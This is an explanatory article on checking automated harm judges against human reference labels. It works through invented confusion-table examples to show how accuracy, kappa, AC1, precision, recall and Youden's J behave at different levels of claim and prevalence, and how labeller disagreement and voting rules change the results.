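# Checking automated harm judges against human labels: single verdicts, harm rates and system rankings

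## What is a harm judge checked against, and at which three levels?

A harm judge is an automated classifier or language model that reads an output of an AI system, such as a chatbot's reply, and labels it harmful or not harmful. Researchers and companies rely on harm judges because a safety test can produce tens of thousands of outputs, and having people read them is slow and expensive. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of such judges, also cites cost as the reason for their spread in red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find where it fails. The judges' verdicts are used to calculate published figures such as the share of a model's outputs that are harmful, the share of attacks that succeeded, and rankings of models by safety. Since judges make mistakes, their users check them against human labels, usually by having someone label some of the same outputs and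 counting how often the two agree.

The check on a harm judge has to fit the claim it is meant to support, because a judge can be accurate at one level and inaccurate at another. A judge can match the human labels on almost 95% of outputs and still report a harm rate more than three times too high. A judge with a badly wrong harm rate can still put two systems in the right order.

### The main forms of judge

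An older kind of harm judge is the toxicity classifier, a model trained on human-rated comments to score text for rudeness and abuse. The best known is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered for free since 2017. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models. Perspective returns a number between 0 and 1, so researchers have to pick a cut-off, such as 0.7, and count everything above it as toxic. Papers often don't report the cut-off. A score of 0.7 also doesn't mean that 70% of readers would object, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic and half not. The service ends on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but many published harm rates depend on its scores.

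A guard model is a language model trained further to sort prompts or responses by a list of harm categories. Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard are common choices, and their lists differ. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a safety test for models that answer with the help of retrieved documents, runs all three and calls a response unsafe when at least two of them flag it. The guards in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) have a middle label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or policy. A strict mode counts such content as unsafe and a loose mode counts it as safe. Two benchmarks of labelled prompts draw the line between safe and unsafe in different places, so the loose mode came closer to the labels on ToxicChat and the strict mode came closer on Aegis.

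The third form is a general-purpose language model with instructions in its prompt. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), the judge receives a question and an answer and replies YES for harmless or NO for harmful. Under its instructions, refusals and incoherent answers count as safe. Three models vote on each response. The distinction between this form and the guard model has become less clear. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model trained for safety classification that takes the developer's written policy as input, whereas a traditional classifier learns the policy only indirectly, from labelled examples. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

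All of these reduce in the end to one yes or no per output, and the arithmetic below needs nothing else.

### Reference labels and validation sets

A judge's verdict is checked against a human label, called the reference label, which stands in for something nobody can observe directly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the judge from the "oracle", the exact criterion for which responses count as undesirable. For a company policy, the oracle would be an expert ruling on whether the response breaks the policy. Reference labels are attempts at such rulings and can be wrong. For example, Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people out of the discussion, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw's instructions to labellers accepted either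 property alone. A judge that reproduced those labels perfectly would still not measure toxicity as Jigsaw publicly defined it.

A validation set consists of outputs that have both a reference label and a judge verdict. Companies often call it a golden set. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the golden set, which is for testing the judge, from the benchmark, which is a set of prompts for testing AI systems. Validation sets vary greatly in size. For *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), one person labelled 185 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* used 6,442 human-verified samples.

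The proportion of harmful to harmless outputs in a validation set matters as much as the set's size. Harmful outputs are scarce, so researchers tend to add extra ones. The 185 responses contained more unsafe cases than a random draw would have. *When Safety Speaks a Language* took 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses for each language, and the judge and humans agreed on about 94% of them. Actual outputs are rarely half harmful. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) covers 41,944 pairs of prompts and responses from seven models, and even for prompts labeled malicious, at least 93% of the responses were safe. Such a shift in proportions barely affects some measures of a judge's quality but completely changes others, as the worked example will show.

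### Three levels of claim

The first level is the single verdict, such as "this output is harmful". A filter that blocks a reply acts on a verdict like this. Checking these verdicts means comparing each one with the reference label for the same output.

At the second level, the claim is about a rate, such as "2% of outputs are harmful". The true figure is the prevalence, the share of outputs in a defined population that are harmful according to the reference labels. The population could be every reply a model gives in a week, or its replies to one list of difficult prompts, and the two can have very different rates. The safety conversations in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) were deliberately difficult, chosen around cases that existing models handled badly, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

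The third level is comparison, such as "system A is safer than system B". The same card includes the claim that Astra performed on par with or better than its predecessor GPT‑5.6 Sol across all safety evaluations. Red-teaming studies make comparisons using the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack is judged to have obtained a harmful output. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a difference in measured rates only describes what happened in the test. Inferring that one system is less safe also requires evidence that the judge measured both systems validly. OpenAI cautions that scores from older system cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones because graders and policies change over time. For example, Hartmann and colleagues recount that Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing it, and that rescoring with the later version changed the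 order of the 37 models in the toxicity benchmark of HELM, a widely used evaluation suite.

### One judge, 10,000 outputs

In an invented example, a judge reviews 10,000 outputs, of which 2% are harmful according to their reference labels. The judge flags 80% of the harmful outputs and passes 95% of the harmless ones. Counting the outputs with each combination of reference label and verdict gives a confusion table.

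| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful by reference label | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Harmless by reference label | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 160 harmful outputs and misses 40. It also flags 490 harmless outputs and passes the other 9,310. The usual measures are all ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
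|---|---|---:|
| Prevalence | Share of all outputs that are harmful | 200 / 10,000 = 2% |
| Apparent prevalence | Share of all outputs that the judge flags | 650 / 10,000 = 6.5% |
| Recall | Share of harmful outputs that the judge flags | 160 / 200 = 0.80 |
| Specificity | Share of harmless outputs that the judge passes | 9,310 / 9,800 = 0.95 |
| Precision | Share of flagged outputs that are harmful | 160 / 650 = 24.6% |
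| Accuracy | Share of verdicts that match the reference label | 9,470 / 10,000 = 94.7% |

Recall also goes by the names sensitivity and true positive rate, and one minus specificity is the false positive rate.

An accuracy of 94.7% is lower than the 98% that a program would score by passing every output without reading it, since 98% of the outputs are harmless. Crude judges can come close to passing everything. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* also tried a detector that searches for fixed strings of text, which labelled less than 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. Such a detector can still have high accuracy where harm is rare.

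The example judge has poor precision. Three of every four flags are false alarms, even though the judge wrongly flags only one harmless output in twenty, because there are 49 harmless outputs for every harmful one. On a balanced validation set of 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless outputs, the same judge would flag 4,000 of the harmful ones and 250 of the harmless ones, so its precision would rise to 94%. Its accuracy would fall to 87.5%. Recall and specificity would stay at 0.80 and 0.95, because each is calculated from only one of the two groups. This assumes that the harms in the balanced set are no easier to spot than those in ordinary use, which may well be false. The rarity of harm probably also lowers precision in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, where existing guard models reached a precision of at most 0.50. Rarity is not the whole explanation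 there, because those guards were built for prompts or for other definitions of harm.

### From verdicts to a harm rate

The share of outputs that a judge flags has two sources, correct flags on harmful outputs and false alarms on harmless ones. Adding them up gives

apparent prevalence = recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

In the example, the equation gives 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.016 + 0.049 = 0.065. The measured harm rate is therefore 6.5%, while the true rate is 2%, and three quarters of the judge's harm verdicts are false alarms. Collot and colleagues use this equation for rates of policy violation, and Chouldechova and colleagues use it for attack success rates.

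Collecting the terms that contain the prevalence makes the equation easier to read:

apparent prevalence = (1 − specificity) + J × prevalence,

where J = recall + specificity − 1. This is Youden's J, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating medical tests. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The program that passes everything also gets 0, despite its accuracy of 98%, because its recall is 0 and its specificity is 1. For the example judge J is 0.75.

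The judge would therefore report a harm rate of 5% for a system that never produced anything harmful, and the reported rate rises by 0.75 percentage points for each percentage point of real harm. When harm is rare, false alarms outnumber the harmful cases the judge misses, so it overstates the rate. It understates the rate when harm is common enough for missed cases to outnumber false alarms. At a true prevalence of 50%, for example, it reports 42.5%.

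At an intermediate prevalence of 20%, this judge's harm rate is exactly right. Of 10,000 outputs, 2,000 are then harmful. The judge misses 400 of them and raises 400 false alarms, so it flags 2,000 in all. These 800 wrong verdicts put its accuracy at 92%, lower than the 94.7% it reached when it overstated the harm rate threefold. Higher accuracy on single verdicts therefore doesn't guarantee a more accurate harm rate, even for the same judge. Someone who knows the judge's recall and specificity can correct the rate by solving the equation for the true prevalence, though the correction has difficulties of its own.

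### From harm rates to a comparison

Suppose that system A has a prevalence of 2% and system B one of 4%, and that the judge errs at the same rates on both. It reports 6.5% for A and 8.0% for B. Both figures are far too high, but the order is right. The floor is the same for both systems, so it cancels in the difference, which leaves the true gap of two points multiplied by J, or 1.5 points. The errors distort the ratio more. B's true prevalence is twice A's, but its reported rate is less than a quarter higher.

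On this basis, Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by J or by balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity), which ranks judges identically. In one of their cases, which judge is better depends on the level of the claim. They tested two judges on 1,000 labelled outputs, 83 of them violations. The stricter judge found 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while the more lenient one found 47 and raised 69. The lenient judge has the higher accuracy (90% against 85%), and it flags 11.6% of outputs, much closer to the true 8.3% than the strict judge's 19.6%. It is therefore the better choice for publishing an uncorrected harm rate. The strict judge has the higher J (0.61 against 0.49), and Collot and colleagues prefer it because their purpose is to compare models. Even for comparison, its advantage looks small here. Its higher J means that a real difference in harm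 rates produces a larger difference in the shares flagged, but because it flags more outputs, its counts also have more random variation. For two systems with similar harm rates near 8%, these two effects almost cancel.

The argument for comparison assumes equal error rates, which Collot and colleagues list among their limitations. A small difference in error rates can reverse a ranking. Suppose system A still has a harm prevalence of 2%, B now has a prevalence of 1%, and the judge's recall is 0.80 on both. But B writes in a style that the judge more often mistakes for harm, so its specificity is 0.94 on B's outputs instead of 0.95. The judge then reports 6.5% for A and 6.7% for B, ranking B as worse even though it produces half as much harm. Such a difference in the judge's recall or specificity between the things being compared is called differential error. The judge's accuracy would barely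 reveal it here, at 94.7% on A's outputs and 93.9% on B's.

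## What do agreement, precision and recall say about single verdicts?

Researchers who validate a harm judge most often report percent agreement, the share of outputs to which the judge and the human give the same label. This is the same measure as accuracy in the worked example, so a program that never flags anything still scores 98%. Statisticians have proposed several replacements that make some allowance for easy agreement, but their results differ widely. For the example judge's 10,000 verdicts, one is 0.35 and another is 0.94.

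### Six statistics for the same verdicts

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the judge and the human would agree if each kept their own share of "harmful" labels but assigned them at random. In the example, the human calls 2% of outputs harmful and the judge 6.5%. By chance, both would choose "harmful" on 0.02 × 0.065 = 0.13% of outputs and "harmless" on 0.98 × 0.935 = 91.63%, for a total of 91.76%. The observed agreement of 94.7% is not much higher, so kappa is 0.0294 / 0.0824 = 0.36.

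Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

The expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from everyone's pooled labels would differ. In the example, 850 of the 20,000 labels are "harmful" (200 from the human and 650 from the judge), so two random draws differ 8.1% of the time. The observed disagreement is 5.3%, which gives an alpha of 0.35. With two labellers and a yes-or-no question, alpha is nearly the same as kappa, but it also handles larger groups of labellers and ordered scales, so it suits checks of human labellers against each other.

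Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, 2m(1 − m), where m is the share of items labelled "harmful", averaged over the two labellers. Here m is 4.25% and the chance term is only 0.081, so AC1 is (0.947 − 0.081) / (1 − 0.081) = 0.94.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. In counts,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms),

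where a hit is a harmful output that the judge flags. The example judge gets 320 / 850 = 0.38. The 9,310 harmless outputs that it correctly passed appear nowhere in the formula, which Collot and colleagues consider a fatal flaw in a statistic for choosing judges. F1 also changes with the class that the researcher treats as positive. If "harmless" is the positive class, the same verdicts score 0.97.

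The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two columns of zeros and ones, the human's and the judge's:

MCC = (hits × correct passes − misses × false alarms) / √(flagged × passed × harmful × harmless).

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 0.43 in the example, and swapping the two classes doesn't change it. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend it because a high value requires good results in all four cells of the confusion table. The algebra supports this. For a judge that does better than guessing, the coefficient is the geometric mean of Youden's J and a second quantity, which is precision plus the share of passed outputs that are harmless, minus 1. The example judge's J is 0.75, but the second quantity is only 0.24 because its precision is poor.

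The table gives all of these for the example judge at two prevalences, and for the program that never flags. At 30% prevalence, the 10,000 outputs divide into 2,400 hits, 600 misses, 350 false alarms and 6,650 correct passes.

| Statistic | Example judge, 2% harmful | Example judge, 30% harmful | Never flags, 2% harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
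| Percent agreement | 94.7% | 90.5% | 98.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.35 | 0.77 | −0.01 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Precision | 0.25 | 0.87 | undefined |
| F1 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.43 | 0.77 | undefined, usually set to 0 |

Agreement, kappa, alpha, AC1, F1 and Matthews correlation don't distinguish misses from false alarms. Suppose a second judge checked a set of outputs that included 650 harmful ones, found only 160 of them and raised 40 false alarms. Its table would match the example judge's table at 2% with the misses and false alarms swapped, so all six statistics would be identical. But the second judge misses three quarters of the harm, while the example judge misses one fifth. A safety team would care a great deal about that difference, and only recall and precision (or the table itself) would show it.

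Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language-model judges and advise researchers to make kappa or alpha the headline figure, with raw agreement beside it. This is sound advice, provided both figures cover the same outputs. On MT-Bench, where a judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie, their agreement figure leaves out the comparisons that humans called ties, but their kappa apparently includes them. They found kappa 34 to 41 percentage points below agreement. Chance can't explain all of that gap, although they attribute it to chance. If the three verdicts were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and a judge with 85% agreement would have a kappa of 0.775, but they report about 0.48. The inconsistent treatment of ties probably explains much of the difference.

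### Is kappa's fall a defect or a warning?

The example judge has the same recall and specificity in both columns, yet its kappa drops from 0.77 to 0.36 as harm becomes rarer. On the widely used Landis and Koch scale, this is a drop from "substantial" to "fair" agreement. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists the scale's bands and notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged that these divisions were arbitrary.

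Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this combination of high agreement and low kappa as a paradox in 1990. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) illustrate it in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* with two sets of 100 cases. Two raters agree on 85 cases in each set. In the first set, the raters use both categories about equally, and kappa is 0.70. In the second, they agree on 80 positive cases and only 5 negative ones, and kappa is 0.32. AC1 rises from 0.70 in the first set to 0.81 in the second.

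Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argues that kappa is at fault because its chance term treats both raters as if they guessed on every case. In Gwet's model, a rater knows the answer for most cases and flips a coin for the rest, so an agreement is due to chance only if at least one rater flipped a coin. When that happens, the two agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters flip coins, so Gwet estimates it from the spread of the labels, inferring more guessing when the split is more even. AC1's chance term is half of that estimate.

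The argument has some merit. Two experts who agree that 97 of 100 outputs are harmless may agree because they can recognize harmless outputs, yet kappa's correction for chance removes most of that agreement. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* presents the same criticism, that kappa does not account for agreement that comes from expertise. Gwet also shows that for raters whose sensitivity equals their specificity, percent agreement is the same at every prevalence, while kappa falls to zero as prevalence approaches 0% or 100%.

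Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, argue that kappa should fall when one category is rare. Two raters who each call 90% of cases positive, independently of each other, will agree on 82% of them. The lowest agreement possible with those shares is 80%, which gives a kappa of −0.11 but an AC1 of 0.76. Vach and Gerke attribute the high AC1 to its chance term, which is the formula for how often two independent raters with the same positive share would *disagree*. As one category becomes rare, this expected disagreement shrinks and AC1 rises.

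For harm judges, Vach and Gerke's objection seems decisive. A judge that flagged 650 of the 10,000 outputs at random would catch about 13 of the 200 harmful ones, but its AC1 would still be 0.91, compared with 0.94 for the example judge. The program that never flags scores higher than both, at 0.98. Gwet's own illustration has the same problem. Two raters classify 125 people, agree that 118 are positive and never agree on a negative. Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03, which Gwet considers absurd because the raters agree on 94% of cases. But if the rare category were "harmful", the two raters would have flagged seven outputs between them, with none in common.

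Gwet's model also assumes that every rating not made at random is correct. That may be reasonable for trained clinicians, but it fits poorly with a judge that consistently mistakes violent fiction for a threat, because that judge's errors aren't random.

The example judge's kappa falls so far because, at 2% prevalence, its false alarms outnumber its hits by three to one. Rarity alone would not cause this fall, since a judge with recall of 0.80 and no false alarms would have a slightly higher kappa at 2% prevalence (0.89) than at 30% (0.85). The example judge's low kappa is therefore a fair warning about its verdicts at 2% prevalence. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* offers some support from epidemiology, where kappa can, under certain conditions, indicate how much labelling errors weaken a measured association.

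Kappa is misleading when treated as a fixed property of the judge, because it also depends on prevalence. A kappa of 0.77 from a validation set that is 30% harmful does not apply to traffic that is 2% harmful, and two papers' kappas are not comparable if their prevalences differ. Collot and colleagues also argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant when one of the two sets of labels is the truth, because agreement statistics were designed for two fallible raters. Their argument holds only to the extent that the reference labels can be trusted.

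Cicchetti and Feinstein's remedy was to report two figures, one for agreement on positive cases and one for agreement on negative cases. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ* recommends the same for medical diagnosis. Positive agreement is the same as F1. For the example judge at 2%, agreement is 0.38 on harmful outputs and 0.97 on harmless ones. Together, these figures describe the judge better than any of the single numbers.

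Any statistic that responds to the rare class also depends on very few cases. In a pilot reported in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026), a language model judged 54 outputs. On whether the output was a refusal, the judge matched the author's labels 98.1% of the time with a kappa of 0.79, but both figures depend on only two refusals. On safety risk, it matched 72.2% of the labels, while always answering "no risk" would have matched 79.6%. It mislabelled all 11 outputs that the author had marked as risky, and its kappa was 0.14, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.33. The pilot is tiny, and its author both wrote and labelled the test items, but it shows why a kappa should be reported with an interval and the number of harmful cases.

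### Precision in a validation set and in use

The example judge's precision was 94% on a balanced validation set but 24.6% at a prevalence of 2%, where there are far more harmless outputs for it to flag by mistake. *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations for AI in medical imaging, therefore recommends checking whether a study's prevalence matches that of the population where the tool will be used.

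Precision at any prevalence follows from recall and specificity:

precision = recall × prevalence / [recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

The same calculation is easier in odds. The example judge flags 80% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. If 2% of outputs are harmful, the odds are 1 to 49 before the flag and 16 to 49 after it, so precision is 16/65, or 24.6%. If only one output in a thousand were harmful, precision would be 1.6%.

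A reader can also use this to convert a published precision when the paper gives neither recall nor specificity. A precision of 94% on a balanced set means the odds that a verdict of harm is correct are about 16 to 1. Multiplying these by the odds of harm in actual use gives the odds that such a verdict is correct there. If the validation set was not balanced, the reader first divides by the odds of harm in that set.

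The conversion depends on an accurate estimate of the false positive rate, which balanced validation sets often measure badly. Suppose a set contains 100 harmless outputs, as *When Safety Speaks a Language* used for each language, and the judge wrongly flags five. The 95% interval for the false positive rate is then about 1.6% to 11.3%. With recall held at 0.80, the judge's precision at 2% prevalence could be anywhere from about 13% to 50%. A team that expects harm to be rare in use should therefore label many more harmless outputs than a balanced design provides. Those outputs should also resemble the ones the judge will be used on, because a judge is less likely to wrongly flag small talk than a harmless question about medication doses.

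### Scores, thresholds and ROC curves

When a judge returns a score, as toxicity classifiers do, raising the cut-off reduces false alarms and increases misses. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible cut-off. It runs from the corner where the judge flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. If the judge guesses at random, the curve follows the diagonal between those corners. J is the vertical distance from that diagonal to the curve at each cut-off.

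The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful output scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

If the example judge gives scores, its verdicts so far could come from a middle cut-off, between a looser one and a stricter one. The counts are again for 10,000 outputs, 200 of them harmful.

| Cut-off | Recall | False positive rate | J | Flags | Harmful outputs caught | Precision | Kappa |
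|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Loose | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 2,144 | 184 | 8.6% | 0.12 |
| Middle | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 650 | 160 | 24.6% | 0.36 |
| Strict | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.495 | 149 | 100 | 67.1% | 0.57 |

Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the cut-off with the highest J, using labelled data that the team does not reuse to test the judge. Here J is highest at the middle cut-off, while kappa is highest at the strict one. They differ because J gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a percentage point of specificity, however many outputs each represents. At 2% prevalence, a point of recall is 2 harmful outputs and a point of specificity is 98 harmless ones, so maximising J means accepting up to 49 false alarms for each additional harmful output caught. Moving from the strict to the middle cut-off adds about 7 false alarms per extra catch, so J rises, but moving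 on to the loose one adds about 61, so J falls. A team should decide explicitly whether to accept as many as 49 false alarms per extra catch.

Researchers disagree about the ROC curve's value as a summary because it does not depend on prevalence. *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* favours the AUC for that stability, while Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, argue for replacing it with the Matthews correlation. A practical drawback when harm is rare is that the AUC averages over the entire curve, including cut-offs that would be of little use. At 2% prevalence, any cut-off with a false positive rate above about 2% produces mostly false alarms, even if the judge catches every harmful output. Nearly all the useful cut-offs therefore lie in a thin strip at the left edge of the curve, where two judges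 with equal AUCs can differ greatly. A precision-recall plot shows that strip more clearly, provided it is drawn for the prevalence expected in use.

### Choosing by use

A filter that blocks outputs without human review needs high precision at the deployment prevalence, since every false alarm withholds a harmless reply. Three in four blocked replies would be harmless at the middle cut-off and one in three at the strict one, but the strict one would let half of the harmful replies through. Which is better depends on how bad the harm is. The strict cut-off looks sensible for insults, but a team might well accept the middle or even the loose one for instructions that could help someone kill people. F1 and kappa can't show which cut-off is better, because they treat misses and false alarms as equally serious.

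When flagged outputs go to human reviewers, low precision matters less because the reviewers can dismiss false alarms. The relevant figures are recall and workload. The middle cut-off gives reviewers 650 outputs to read, about four for each real harm. The loose cut-off more than triples the reading and finds 24 more harmful outputs. Reviewers see only the outputs the judge flagged, so even high precision among those does not show how many harms the judge missed.

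Measuring a rate is different again, because nobody acts on the individual verdicts and errors in opposite directions can cancel. The team instead needs to know the judge's recall and specificity accurately at the cut-off it used. For the same 10,000 outputs, the three cut-offs give reported harm rates of 21.4%, 6.5% and 1.5%, when the true rate is 2%. The strict cut-off comes closest only because its 49 false alarms happen to offset about half of its 100 misses, and at another prevalence it could be far off. If 30% of the outputs were harmful, for example, it would report 15.4%.

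## What if the human labels disagree or are wrong?

So far, every mismatch between the judge and the reference label has counted as the judge's error. This is fair only if other people would have given the same label, and people often disagree about harm. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 chatbot conversations, in which the human was trying to provoke unsafe replies. They discarded the ratings of 19 people for poor work, which left 104 ratings per conversation. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, calculated a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.20 for agreement among these raters.

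### Why labellers disagree

Some labellers are careless. Aroyo and colleagues removed people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. A careless label is wrong by the labeller's own standards, since they would change it if they read the conversation again attentively. When a judge's verdict differs from such a label, the verdict may well be right. Random mistakes tend to cancel out across labellers, so collecting more labels helps.

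Careful people also disagree when the definition of harm is unclear. Suppose labellers must flag dangerous information, and a short story describes how a character makes a poison. One labeller flags it because the method is real, and another passes it because it is fiction. Nobody can say whether the judge erred until the team decides how to treat fiction. Settling that requires better instructions, not more labels. Even clear instructions can define harm badly. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately absurd example of defining a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Labellers would agree almost perfectly, but their labels would have nothing to do with safety.

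A yes-or-no question makes labellers pick one answer even when they find both reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call this a forced choice. If people tend to answer "yes" in such cases and the judge tends to answer "no", their labels differ even though both would rate the output as borderline. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if nobody answers carelessly, the number of people who found both answers reasonable cannot be worked out from forced choices. Adding a "maybe" option solves this. In their simulations, one rating per output with that option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

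Finally, people who read carefully and share a definition can still disagree, for example over whether a joke about a religion is hateful. Collecting more labels then only measures the split more precisely. A judge whose verdict matches the minority view has not made the kind of mistake a careless labeller makes, and its "error rate" depends on whose view the team adopts.

A team can only partly separate these causes, by asking the same people to label some outputs again and by checking whether clearer instructions reduce disagreement. Disagreement that remains after both steps probably reflects real differences of judgement. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully distinguish sincere disagreement from noise in their data.

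### Five labellers and three harm rates

Most validation studies combine several ratings into one reference label, usually by majority vote. In an invented example, five people rate each of 10,000 outputs. Of these outputs, 10% get a flag from at least one person, 4% from a majority and 1% from all five. The example judge and a stricter judge label the same outputs.

| People who flag the output | Outputs | Flagged by example judge | Flagged by stricter judge |
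|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 9,000 | 270 | 40 |
| 1 or 2 | 600 | 210 | 60 |
| 3 or 4 | 300 | 222 | 154 |
| All 5 | 100 | 98 | 96 |
| Total | 10,000 | 800 | 350 |

If the majority decides what is harmful, the example judge has its usual recall of 0.80 and specificity of 0.95. Its scores are different under the other two rules, even though its verdicts are the same.

| An output is harmful if flagged by | Prevalence | Example judge: recall | Specificity | Precision | J | Stricter judge: J |
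|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At least one person | 10% | 0.53 | 0.97 | 66% | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| A majority | 4% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 40% | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| All five | 1% | 0.98 | 0.93 | 12% | 0.91 | 0.93 |

The example judge's harm rate is 8% in every row, which is slightly below the human rate under the most inclusive rule, twice the majority rate and eight times the unanimous rate. It has a higher J than the stricter judge under the first two rules, but a lower J when harm requires all five votes. Reporting "recall 0.80" without the voting rule therefore leaves out part of the definition of harm. The number of labellers also matters, because each additional person can only raise the share of outputs that at least one person flags and can only lower the share that everyone flags.

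The choice of raters can matter as much as the method of counting their votes. In DICES, a trust and safety expert also labeled each conversation, and a pool of five experts verified the labels. The expert label and the crowd's majority vote differed on 34% of the conversations. Only the expert considered 30% unsafe, and only the crowd considered 4% unsafe, so the experts' harm rate was 26 percentage points higher. A judge that matched the crowd's majority perfectly would look much too lenient to the experts. These experts also write the guidelines for raters, so their labels are the better reference for whether a reply breaks company policy. For claims about what ordinary users find unsafe, the crowd is the better reference, provided its members resemble those users.

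Guerdan and colleagues tested how such choices affect the selection of a toxicity judge. They compared five older language models on Civil Comments, a set of human-rated online comments. The data merge "not toxic" with "hard to say", so the researchers had to assume how many of the raters who gave that combined answer would also have accepted "toxic" as reasonable. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters would have accepted that label. When the assumed share was 30%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the judge that agreed best with the majority vote, made the same allow-or-block decision as the humans on 55% of comments, while Mistral Small did so on 84%. The paper's headline figure, that common validation methods can select a judge that performs 34% worse, comes from this gap.

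Mistral Small probably had an advantage because it flagged nearly every comment. As the assumed share rose from 0% to 40%, its match with human decisions rose from 6% to 100%. A judge that flagged nearly everything would show the same rise if the share of comments counted as toxic rose by that amount. The study is therefore weak evidence that Mistral Small is a good judge, but it shows that an assumption about undecided raters can change which judge comes out best.

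### Agreeing as well as humans agree with each other

When people disagree about labels, a judge cannot match all of them. A kappa of 0.75 might be poor on an easy task and excellent on a hard one, so researchers often compare the judge's agreement with humans to the humans' agreement with each other.

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to 54 language models in *Judge's Verdict*. The task was to score answers for accuracy against a reference answer, which is probably easier to agree on than harm. Three annotators scored 1,994 answers after studying examples and passing a pilot phase, and their average kappa with each other was 0.801. The 36 models whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score went on to a second test. The researchers added each of these models to the group of annotators and calculated how many standard deviations its average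 kappa was from the human average. They called 23 models "human-like" because they were within one standard deviation, and another four "super-consistent" because they agreed with the humans more than the humans typically agreed with each other.

A judge doesn't have to be exceptionally accurate to beat the human benchmark, which is the rate at which two labellers agree. If two labellers are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question and err independently, they agree on 82% of outputs, while a perfect judge would agree with each of them on 90%. Under these conditions, a judge that matches the benchmark is about as accurate as one labeller. Careless labellers agree with each other less often, which lowers the benchmark.

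The comparison also fails to detect a one-sided judge. Suppose two people label 1,000 outputs and each flags 100, with 75 in common. They disagree on 50 outputs, and their kappa is 0.72. A judge flags everything that either person flagged, plus 25 more outputs, for a total of 150. It also disagrees with each person on 50 outputs, but its kappa with each is 0.77, so it passes. Yet its harm rate is 15%, while both people's is 10%. The two people's rates match because each flags 25 outputs that the other doesn't, whereas all of the judge's disagreements with them are extra flags. Comparing the share of outputs flagged by the judge and by each person would reveal this bias.

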